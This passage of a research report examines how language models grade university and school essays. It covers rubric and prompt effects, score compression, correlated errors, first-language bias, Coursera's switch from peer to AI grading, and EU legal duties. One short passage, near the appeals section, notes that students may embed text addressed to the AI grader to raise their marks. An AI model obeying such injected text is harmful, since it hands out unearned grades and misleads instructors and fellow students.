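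The choice of prompt mattered most for Gemini, whose RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points. Claude's ranged from 10.5 to 11.7 and GPT-5.4's only from 8.8 to 9.5. Each model did best with a different prompt. Claude and Gemini both did best with no criteria and the expected grades, but Claude's best prompt put the degree class first, while Gemini's used a separate judgment on each criterion. GPT-5.4 did best with the one-line descriptions, the warning about bunching, and separate judgments.

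Telling the models what grades to expect reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini but didn't help GPT-5.4. Correctly warning each model about its own bias didn't reliably improve any model's accuracy, and it made Claude slightly less accurate.

The best prompt also differed between universities, and prompts that worked well at one often did poorly at another. Correlations between the universities' prompt rankings ranged from −0.61 to +0.53. The evidence for this is weaker than for the differences between models, because the Cambridge rankings are based on only 27 assignments. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between universities may be noise, so for each model they used the same prompt design at all three.

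### Why didn't the full rubric help?

Providing the full rubric instead of no rubric made almost no difference to the accuracy of Claude and GPT-5.4, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. In the astronomy-course experiment, by contrast, the instructor's rubric made GPT-4 less generous and, at least in astrobiology, more accurate.

The most likely reason is that the rubrics contain different kinds of information. The astrobiology rubric divides 10 points among specific things a short answer should contain. Cambridge's criteria describe a First as showing "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis", and an upper second as showing good knowledge and clear argument. They don't specify how good "excellent" is. The model's training data probably also included many such descriptions, so the full rubric may add little information about British degree classes.

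A second possible reason is that GPT-4 was too lenient without a rubric, and the rubric mainly corrected that. The models of 2026 were already stricter than the psychology instructors on average, so a rubric had no leniency to correct. Both explanations are inferences, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of rubric with the same models and students.

Results for short answers fit the first explanation. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the psychology study, to grade a handwritten computer graphics midterm at a Saudi university, giving it a marking scheme and detailed grading rules. On 20 exam papers worth 20 marks each, the model's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with AlGhamdi's and an average error of 0.85 marks. Its grades were least reliable on questions that involved drawings.

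The comparison somewhat favors the exam, because some of its questions were multiple choice and small errors can cancel out in a total over several questions. AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human grader, and the study didn't test the model without the marking scheme. But the gap between 0.97 and the 0.43 to 0.63 that Claude's rankings reached on the psychology assignments is too large for these differences to explain easily.

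Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, divided the grading of longer answers into narrow criteria. They had 15 open-weight models score 631 German responses in economics and medicine on 103 criteria. On 91 of the criteria, the best combination of model and prompt could replace one of the human raters without lowering the group's agreement. The researchers tried 523 prompt configurations, so some of that success may come from choosing the best one after seeing the results. Replacing a rater without lowering agreement is also easier when the raters already disagree.

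Detailed marking schemes don't always help, even in subjects with clear right answers. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* found that some models graded more accurately without a formal scheme, and suggests that the scheme may have overloaded them. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.64 with a human marker on questions tied to a syllabus, and asking a model directly for marks worked better than a pipeline that split the marking into steps. An instructor therefore needs to test a prompt on some hand-graded answers before relying on it.

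### Compression

In psychology, when instructors marked two assignments 10 points apart, all three models marked them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The next table shows how this affected work at different levels.

| Instructor's mark | Average difference between the models' mark and the instructor's |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
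| 70 or more | −11.9 |

The models therefore marked an average First as an upper second and passed some failing work. Random variation can't explain this pattern, because when Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, it gave nearly the same marks every time.

Even a perfect judge would show some of the error at the extremes, because of regression to the mean. For example, if instructors' marks average 63 and have a reliability of 0.7, a perfect judge would seem about 5 points too generous on work the instructors marked 45. It would also score two assignments 7 points apart, on average, when the instructors scored them 10 apart.

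The models' 2.5 to 3 points would match those of a perfect judge only if the instructors' reliability were about 0.27. Laming found reliability that low in one year of one examination, but it is unlikely to be that low across 50 psychology modules. Most of the compression is therefore probably real, although the errors of nearly 12 points at the extremes make it look larger than it is.

Compression varies between models and tasks. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), a 10-point difference in human marks became about 7 points in the marks from OpenAI's o3, which correlated with the human marks at 0.84. The older o1 did much worse, and the best-fit line for its marks implies that it would be expected to give even a worthless answer about 88 percent.

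*Close in Order, Off in Scale* found score compression in all 18 open-weight models it tested on 1,000 American school essays. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that human raters had given the top score of 6, and 2.15 to essays with the lowest score of 1. Larger or newer models were not reliably better. For example, GLM-5.3 had a QWK of 0.50, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 had the highest of the 18, at 0.60.

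### Why a panel of models hardly helps

Averaging several graders' scores works well when the graders make different mistakes. If three graders' errors were equally large and unrelated, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the errors by 42 percent. If each pair of graders' errors had a correlation of c instead, averaging would multiply the standard deviation by √[(1 + 2c)/3].

In the psychology study, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.90 to 0.93. With c = 0.91, the formula gives a reduction of only 3 percent. The actual reduction was close to this. Across all three universities, the individual models had RMSEs of 9.5 or 9.6 points, and their average had an RMSE of 9.3. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were unrelated.

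The school essays gave a similar result. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the median of the best three models' scores had a QWK of 0.59, slightly below the best single model's 0.60, and adding weaker models lowered the QWK further.

It is less certain that the models were wrong whenever they agreed with one another. If an instructor undervalues a good essay, the marks from three accurate models will all seem too high. Corsi and colleagues removed the influence of the instructor's mark from the correlation between models and still got 0.74 to 0.78, but three models that detected something the instructor missed would also produce a high correlation. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they agreed with the instructors least. The researchers take this as a sign that consensus among models doesn't indicate accuracy, but the instructors there may also have marked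 inconsistently. Only a second set of human marks would show which explanation is right.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. It varied little within each model, and for Gemini and GPT-5.4, errors were slightly larger when confidence was higher.

### Shifting and stretching the marks

Claude's marks were too low on average. Adding 3.9 points to all of them raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced its MAE from 7.4 to 6.7 points.

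A similar correction for compression is to stretch the marks until they are as spread out as the instructors'. For Claude, this raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the MAE to 7.6, slightly higher than before any correction.

A simplified example shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose the instructor's marks have a standard deviation of 10 and the model's marks have a standard deviation of 5, with the same average and a correlation of 0.5. The RMSE is then √(10² + 5² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 5), or 8.7, and the approximate formula for QWK gives 0.40. Doubling the distance of the model's marks from the average raises their standard deviation to 10. QWK rises to 0.50 because the spreads now match, but the RMSE also rises, to √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10), or 10, which is the same as giving every student the average.

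Stretching the model's marks enlarges its bad judgments along with its good ones. An essay that the model put 5 points above average moves to 10 above, whether or not the model was right to put it there. With a correlation of 0.5, the RMSE is lowest when the model's marks have half the instructor's spread. A cautious grader who was unsure would therefore compress marks somewhat, which keeps the typical error small but most distorts the marks of students with the best and worst work.

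A correction works better if it adds information. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each score should begin, then tested the result on the remaining essays. After this correction, the average of the three best models reached a QWK of 0.62. Essay length alone reached 0.69, and the models and length together reached 0.76, about the level at which human raters agree on these essays. With only 25 human-scored essays, the combination still reached 0.72.

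Human raters gave longer school essays higher scores, perhaps because better writers had more to say, so relying on length is an easy way to match their scores. But an instructor should hesitate to use it for real grades, because once students know that length counts, they can write more without writing better.

### Which features of the writing affect the marks?

The three models' marks seem to depend more than instructors' marks do on measurable features of the prose. Corsi and colleagues calculated 33 such features for each psychology assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling errors and word count. Human marks correlated reliably with five features, and the models' average mark correlated reliably with 20. Six combinations of these features, together with the university, explained 11 percent of the variation in human marks and 32 to 37 percent of the variation in each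 model's marks.

Part of that gap comes from inconsistent human marking, since no feature of an essay can explain a marker's random errors. If half the variation in the human marks were random, the features would explain about 22 percent of the rest, still well below the figures for the models. The clearest difference is that all three models gave higher marks to writing with complex sentences and difficult prose, while the instructors' marks had no detectable relationship with it.

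These are correlations, so they don't prove that rewriting an essay in longer sentences would raise its mark. The marks could reflect some other quality that tends to accompany complex prose. A direct test would change an essay's style without changing its argument and have the models mark both versions.

Length is one surface feature that models respond to less strongly than people do. On the American school essays, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.73 for human raters and 0.42 for the typical model. The models were more generous to short essays and harsher on long ones than the human raters were. GPT-4 did the opposite when it overrated the rambling astrobiology answer, so that one case is a poor guide to how newer models treat length.

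### Can a model learn to mimic a marker?

None of the prompts in the psychology study included marked essays. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, supplied human marks to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant in a study of 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. Staff had marked the essays, which were about 1,500 words long, on seven criteria. The "training" took place in the chat window and didn't change the models themselves.

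The researchers compared four procedures. In the first, they gave the model the rubric and one essay per chat. In the second, they gave it the essays one after another in the same chat. The third added the human marks, and the fourth added the markers' written feedback.

The human marks averaged 66.1. GPT-5.1's average was 3.6 points lower with separate chats and 7.3 points higher with a shared chat. Adding human marks, with or without feedback, reduced the 7.3-point gap to between 2 and 4 points. GPT-4o's average was also higher than the human average, by about 7 points in the shared chat and by 5 points after it received both marks and feedback.

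Marks and feedback therefore brought the average closer than the shared chat alone did, but the models' marks on the individual criteria were still less spread out than the human marks. This was true under every procedure, though the models' marks were most spread out in separate chats without any training.

The language models' marks barely rose with the human marks. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the language models, and an essay with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. Inconsistent human marking may explain some of this, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Several members of staff marked the essays, but only one marked each, so differences in their strictness would look like differences in quality.

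The result also seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that graded examples help. One possible reason is that the grading standards differ. Graded short essays by English learners show a model what each level of language looks like, but the bioscience students answered 21 different questions, so the mark on one essay is little help in grading an essay on another question.

### Lenient in one class, strict in another

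Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported Kay and colleagues' findings on 26 August. The headline is true of seven of the eight combinations of model and procedure, although in one of the seven the difference was not significant. The article also mentions a 40-mark gap on one essay, which was for a single criterion, organisation. The largest gap in overall marks was 24 points, and in that case the model gave the lower mark.

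Other 2026 studies found that models graded more strictly than instructors on average. All three models were stricter than the psychology instructors at all three universities. Wut, Chan and Wong (2026), in *Killing Educators’ Nightmare*, had Microsoft's Copilot, running ChatGPT 5, mark 126 business essays in Hong Kong. Copilot's average grade was 67.2 and the lecturer's was 70.4. The researchers call this difference in averages small, but the correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.42, and the published figures imply an RMSE of 12.2 points, slightly more than the 11.7 from giving every essay the lecturer's average.

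A model that compresses marks toward a central value can look lenient in one class and strict in another. Suppose each mark it gives is only 30 percent as far from 62 as the instructor's mark. If the instructor's average is 55, the model's will be 59.9, so it will look lenient by about 5 points. If the instructor's average is 70, the model's will be 64.4, so it will look strict by nearly 6. Such a model should also look strict in an online course where most students earn close to full marks.

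The average mark a model gives also varies, as GPT-5.1's 11-point swing on the same bioscience essays shows. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1,000. All of them correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most and least generous models were 219 points apart. Replacing a model with a newer version changed the average score in all five cases tested, by as much as 133 points.

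A mid-course update could therefore change students' grades even if their work stayed the same. Sunkavalli detected four of the five shifts by scoring the same 20 essays before and after an update. Adjusting a model to 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the removable error, but the model still disagreed with the human raters about many individual essays.

### Models released since March 2026

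The newest models with agreement figures in these studies are Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* tested them on 50 of its school essays, with a rubric but no examples or later correction. Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.75 and Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, about the same as the 0.745 between human raters. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.61 on the same essays.

This result is promising for the newer models, but the 95 percent interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. The essays are also from a public collection, so some of them, with their scores, may have been in the models' training data. Opus 4.6's weak results on university essays may not hold for its successors, but a good score on school essays doesn't show that those successors can recognise a First in psychology.

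Corsi and colleagues left out 172 short assessment items from the same universities because they considered these a different kind of work. Having newer models mark both the short items and the long assignments could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. The results would show whether the models track instructors better on short answers and whether compression on essays has decreased.

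The psychology study and the tests by AlGhamdi, Kay and colleagues, and Wut and colleagues did not include peer graders, and Boies's study of ChatGPT-5 did not settle how the model compares with them. The Arizona group's 120 answers already have peer grades, so they would allow a more direct comparison. If a newer model and a second instructor graded those answers, researchers could measure how much the model improves on GPT-4's 14 percent error and how much of the remaining error comes from the instructor.

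## What changes for students when a model grades instead of their peers?

Coursera students graded by a model instead of by classmates got their grades much sooner and failed more often. Coursera (2024) announced these results on 5 September, after a beta test in which an unnamed model used the instructors' rubrics to grade about 300,000 text submissions.

| | Peers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a grade | 15 hours | 1 minute or less |
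| First attempts that passed | 88% | 72% |
| Average grade | – | 3% lower than peers' |
| Average length of feedback | about 7 characters | 326 characters |

The figure of 7 characters follows from Coursera's statement that the AI group received 45 times as much feedback. Seven characters is shorter than "Good job", so many peers probably left the comment box empty. Some waits were also much longer than the average. Shah, the chief executive of Class Central, recalls waiting about a week for a peer grade in one of Coursera's most popular courses.

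When a model graded instead of peers, the share of first attempts that failed rose from 12 to 28 percent, although the average grade fell by only 3 percent. Suppose both figures cover the same submissions, and only the 16 in every 100 that went from passing to failing got lower grades. Those submissions then lost an average of about 19 points out of 100 (3/0.16), so most must have earned partial marks rather than zeros. A fairly small change in strictness can therefore decide whether many students pass, and an instructor who switches from peers to a model may need to reconsider the pass mark.

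### Stricter grades and better grades

Coursera presents the lower grades as a sign of rigor, but without instructor grades nobody can check whether they are more accurate. A stricter grader can make more mistakes than a lenient one. Suppose an instructor would pass 72 of 100 submissions. A model that also passes 72 could, at worst, fail 28 that deserve to pass and pass the 28 that deserve to fail, for 56 mistakes. Peers who pass the instructor's 72 and 16 others make only 16. But peers in the Arizona courses were lenient enough that some extra strictness would have helped. Coursera's figures are consistent with the AI grades being either more or less accurate than peer grades. Coursera also doesn't explain how learners ended up in the AI group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

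Learners could switch back to peer grading, and 7 percent did, 84 percent of whom had not passed. If each learner submitted once and 28 percent failed, about one in five of those who failed switched, compared with about one in 60 of those who passed. Coursera staff reviewed failing cases by hand to check the model's accuracy. The announcement does not include the results of that review, which would be the closest thing to a comparison with instructor grades. The results would also show little about undeserved passes, because students rarely complain about those.

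The company also reports that 16.7 percent more learners finished their course within a day of seeing a peer-reviewed assignment. Faster grading alone could cause this. A student who submits the last assignment ten hours after opening it will finish within the day if the grade takes a minute, but not if it takes 15 hours. We can't tell from this figure whether more students finished eventually.

It isn't clear how widely Coursera now uses the feature. When Coursera announced it, it was available only in some regions and excluded material that counts towards a degree. Class Central counted 2,704 courses with peer review, which is a rough guide to how many courses AI grading could affect, but not to how many have adopted it.

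Universities that use Coursera's campus service got a more limited tool, which suggests scores and feedback but leaves the final decision to human graders, according to *Coursera launches a new suite of Academic Integrity features*, which Maggioncalda wrote when he was the company's chief executive. *Update on Coursera's AI and Academic Integrity Play*, published by On EdTech, reported pilots of the campus tools at several universities in India and Malaysia and at some American institutions.

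### What do students learn from AI feedback?

Students seem to like AI feedback. In the beta test, 90 percent of the learners who rated it gave it a thumbs up, and Maggioncalda reports that 97 percent of surveyed subscribers in a pilot preferred AI grading to peer grading. The best evidence on whether students learn more from it comes from two experiments in ordinary university courses.

In *Man vs Machine*, Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024) randomly assigned 110 economics students at a London university to get feedback from an instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4. The assignments in each course were linked, so feedback on one could help with the next. Second-year students, for example, submitted a research proposal and then the finished project. An instructor graded everything without knowing which group a student was in, and the students didn't know where their feedback came from.

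The next table shows the difference in later grades, in standard deviations, between students who received ChatGPT feedback and students who received instructor feedback. The approximate 95 percent intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Feedback | All students | Students who opened the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.20 (−0.60 to 0.20) | −0.26 (−0.53 to 0.02) |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.01 (−0.37 to 0.39) | −0.08 (−0.31 to 0.14) |

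The penalty for ChatGPT 3.5 is significant only at the 10 percent level, and only among students who opened the feedback. Chevalier and colleagues still consider it large enough to advise against using that model for feedback. They also conclude that ChatGPT 4 helps learning as well as a human does. The data can't establish this, because even among students who opened the feedback, the interval for ChatGPT 4 includes a penalty of 0.31, which is larger than the estimated penalty for ChatGPT 3.5.

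Among students who opened AI feedback, the estimated effect on non-white students' later grades was −0.49 standard deviations for ChatGPT 3.5 and −0.28 for ChatGPT 4, while the estimates for white students were slightly positive. The paper reports that non-white students' later grades were 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations lower, but those figures are the gap between the effects on the two groups. The researchers tested four student characteristics with each model, so a result like this is more likely to arise by chance than the individual p-values suggest. ChatGPT also received no names, so a real difference would have to come from the writing or from how students used the comments.

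The London study had no peer feedback group. *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, by Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, reports an experiment that included one, with 90 students on an education course at the University of Zurich. The students applied what they had learned to an invented school evaluation, received feedback from a teacher, a classmate or GPT-4, and revised their work. GPT-4 had the lecture slides, readings and rubric. All the feedback followed the same template, and students didn't know its source.

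GPT-4's feedback led to the smallest improvements. After adjustment for first-draft quality, students averaged 3.04 out of 4 for argumentation with teacher feedback and 2.59 with GPT-4 feedback. For formal quality, which covers referencing, errors and length, the averages were 4.64 out of 6 with teacher feedback, 4.65 with peer feedback and 4.17 with GPT-4 feedback. The average first draft had scored 2.56 for argumentation and 4.16 for formal quality, so the GPT-4 group hardly improved on either. The three groups' content scores did not differ detectably.

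With about 30 students in each group, these results are far from conclusive, and the differences in formal quality only just reached significance. (The paper's discussion also ranks peer feedback above GPT-4's for argumentation, but the researchers' own test did not find that difference significant.)

Students' opinions of the feedback were nearly the reverse of its effects. On a 10-point scale, they rated GPT-4's feedback 8.49 for fairness, peers' 8.07 and teachers' 6.69. They were also more willing to accept feedback from peers than from teachers. This may be because teachers' comments were more critical and asked for more work. Students can prefer feedback that helps them less, so Coursera's satisfaction figures are weak evidence about learning.

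The Zurich results may not carry over to a MOOC, because peers there had to comment on at least three of the nine criteria and write a summary of 120 to 200 words, far more than the average Coursera peer wrote. AI feedback could be worse than good peer feedback and still better than what many MOOC students receive. Weidlich and colleagues cite research by Meyer and others in which AI feedback improved students' revisions compared with no feedback.

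Every student in the Zurich experiment also reviewed a classmate's work before getting any feedback, and waited seven days for that feedback. Both conditions change when a platform replaces peers with a model. On Coursera, a student with an AI grade may no longer review anyone's work but can start revising within a minute. Skipping the review might reduce learning, while faster feedback might increase it. Because these conditions were the same for all the Zurich students, the experiment can't establish which matters more.

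Warner (2025) argues in *AI Can't Do Student Peer Review* that before using a model, one should ask what is important about the human activity it might replace. Part of the value of peer grading comes from reading other students' work and deciding what is wrong with it, and an accurate grade from a model can't replace that practice.

A model can instead help human graders write feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students in a large undergraduate course. Students revised their work better when the people who wrote their feedback had seen AI suggestions. But a person must still write feedback on every submission, so this would save a MOOC instructor little time unless peers wrote it.

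### Who might get an unfair grade?

A fair grader can give two groups different average grades if the quality of their work differs. To test a model for unfairness, researchers therefore compare its grades on essays that human raters scored alike, or they keep the essay the same and change the information they give it about the writer.

The Learning Agency's *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* describes a study that used the second method, giving four popular models information about a student's identity, learning needs or motivation. The substance and tone of the feedback changed in line with stereotypes, even though the essay was identical. The study examined feedback rather than grades, but its results are a good reason for instructors to leave such information out of the prompt.

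A model may still pick up clues about the writer from the writing itself. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, using GPT-4o on 5,592 essays by American school students. The model scored each essay from 1 to 6 in one session and, in separate sessions, guessed the writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language.

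GPT-4o declined to guess the writer's gender for about 92 percent of the essays. It nearly always guessed first language, and was right 82 percent of the time on average. Guessing "native" every time would have been right more often, because 90 percent of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o must have mistaken many of them for non-native speakers.

Gender made little difference to the scores, but first language mattered more. Among writers whose first language GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the other writers, the average error was 0.04 points larger for native speakers.

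The guess can't have affected the score, because the two came from separate sessions. More likely, the essays GPT-4o recognised as non-native contained more unusual grammar and wording, which also made them harder to score. It is also unclear from the main results whether non-native writers lost or gained.

Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kwako and Ormerod (2024), who trained a language model called XLNet only to score essays and found that its internal calculations still contained information about the writers' demographic groups. A model can carry such information without using it to set a grade, so the experiment shows how bias could arise but not how large it is.

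*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) has much more data on non-native writers. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open-weight model, on 480 scored essays, then had it score the 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, whose writers speak 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model scored essays by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, on a scale that runs to 5.

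Gaps of this size can change a student's score band. Among essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model rated 48 percent of those by Japanese speakers as medium, compared with 14 percent of those by German speakers.

Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model may respond unfairly to features of writing that depend on the writer's first language, or essays in the same band may differ in quality, since the high band covers scores from 4.0 to 5.0. The raters placed 61 percent of the German speakers' essays in that band and 17 percent of the Japanese speakers', so a typical German speaker's essay in the band may be nearer the top.

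The published figures fit the second explanation better than the paper suggests. Across the 11 languages, the share of speakers' essays that human raters placed in the high band correlates at 0.94 with the model's tendency to score those speakers above others in the same band. Hindi speakers, for example, had the second-largest share of high essays, and the model scored them well above average for their band even though they belong to neither the European nor the East Asian group. Real differences in quality within the bands would produce this pattern. Some unfairness could remain. Ruling it out would require the raters' original scores, which the public collection doesn't include.

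There is less evidence on race and ethnicity. Chevalier and colleagues also had both versions of ChatGPT grade 417 submissions that an instructor had graded. Non-white students' grades were 0.04 standard deviations lower than white students' when the instructor graded, 0.03 lower with ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.12 higher with ChatGPT 4. None of these gaps was significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap that would matter to students, since the interval for ChatGPT 4 runs from about −0.07 to 0.30.

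In the same analysis, ChatGPT 3.5 graded the groups similarly but also failed to distinguish students with stronger academic records from weaker ones, so a grader without group bias can still be a poor one. Students with above-average first-year grades later got higher grades than other students from the instructor, by 0.33 standard deviations, and from ChatGPT 4, by 0.23. For ChatGPT 3.5, the difference was almost exactly zero.

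Peers have biases too. Kulkarni and colleagues found that they favored work from their own country. None of these studies compares how peers and models grade the same work across groups of students, so it is unknown whether switching to a model makes grading fairer. A student with four peer graders may get a mixture of biases, while a platform that uses one model applies the same bias to everyone.

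Some students may also try to influence the model. Because the student's answer is part of the prompt, including text addressed to the grader can sometimes raise the grade. A human grader would usually notice such text.

### Appeals and human review

*The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) calls for care in how and when instructors use AI for grading. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the grades, but in a large course this soon brings back the original problem of more grading than instructors have time for. If all 300,000 submissions in Coursera's test were first attempts, about 84,000 failed. At ten minutes each, checking just those would take 14,000 hours.

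Reviewing only the grades that students dispute takes far less time, but it corrects only grades that are too low, because a student with an undeserved pass has no reason to appeal. An instructor could also check whether the model is too lenient or too strict overall by grading a small random sample without seeing the model's grades, which could otherwise influence the instructor's judgment.

Coursera's option to switch back to peer grading is a weak form of appeal. Peers pass more first attempts than the model does, so a student whom the model fails has a good chance of doing better with peers even if the model was right. An appeal to the instructor, or to someone the instructor has trained, would correct mistakes better.

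The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these safeguards legal duties in the European Union. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions. This covers universities and schools at all levels, but it is less clear whether it covers a MOOC whose certificate carries no academic credit. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

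The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A university that uses the system must assign trained staff with the authority to override it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students that it is in use. If a decision significantly affects students and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but this right does not entitle them to a new grade.

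The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, and gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A tool that proposes a grade for an instructor to approve would be harder to exempt, because the proposal is likely to influence the final grade.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in this category, so the original date may change.

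The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A grade that decides whether someone gets a degree is more likely to have such an effect than one failed assignment in a free course, especially if the student can resubmit it the same day.
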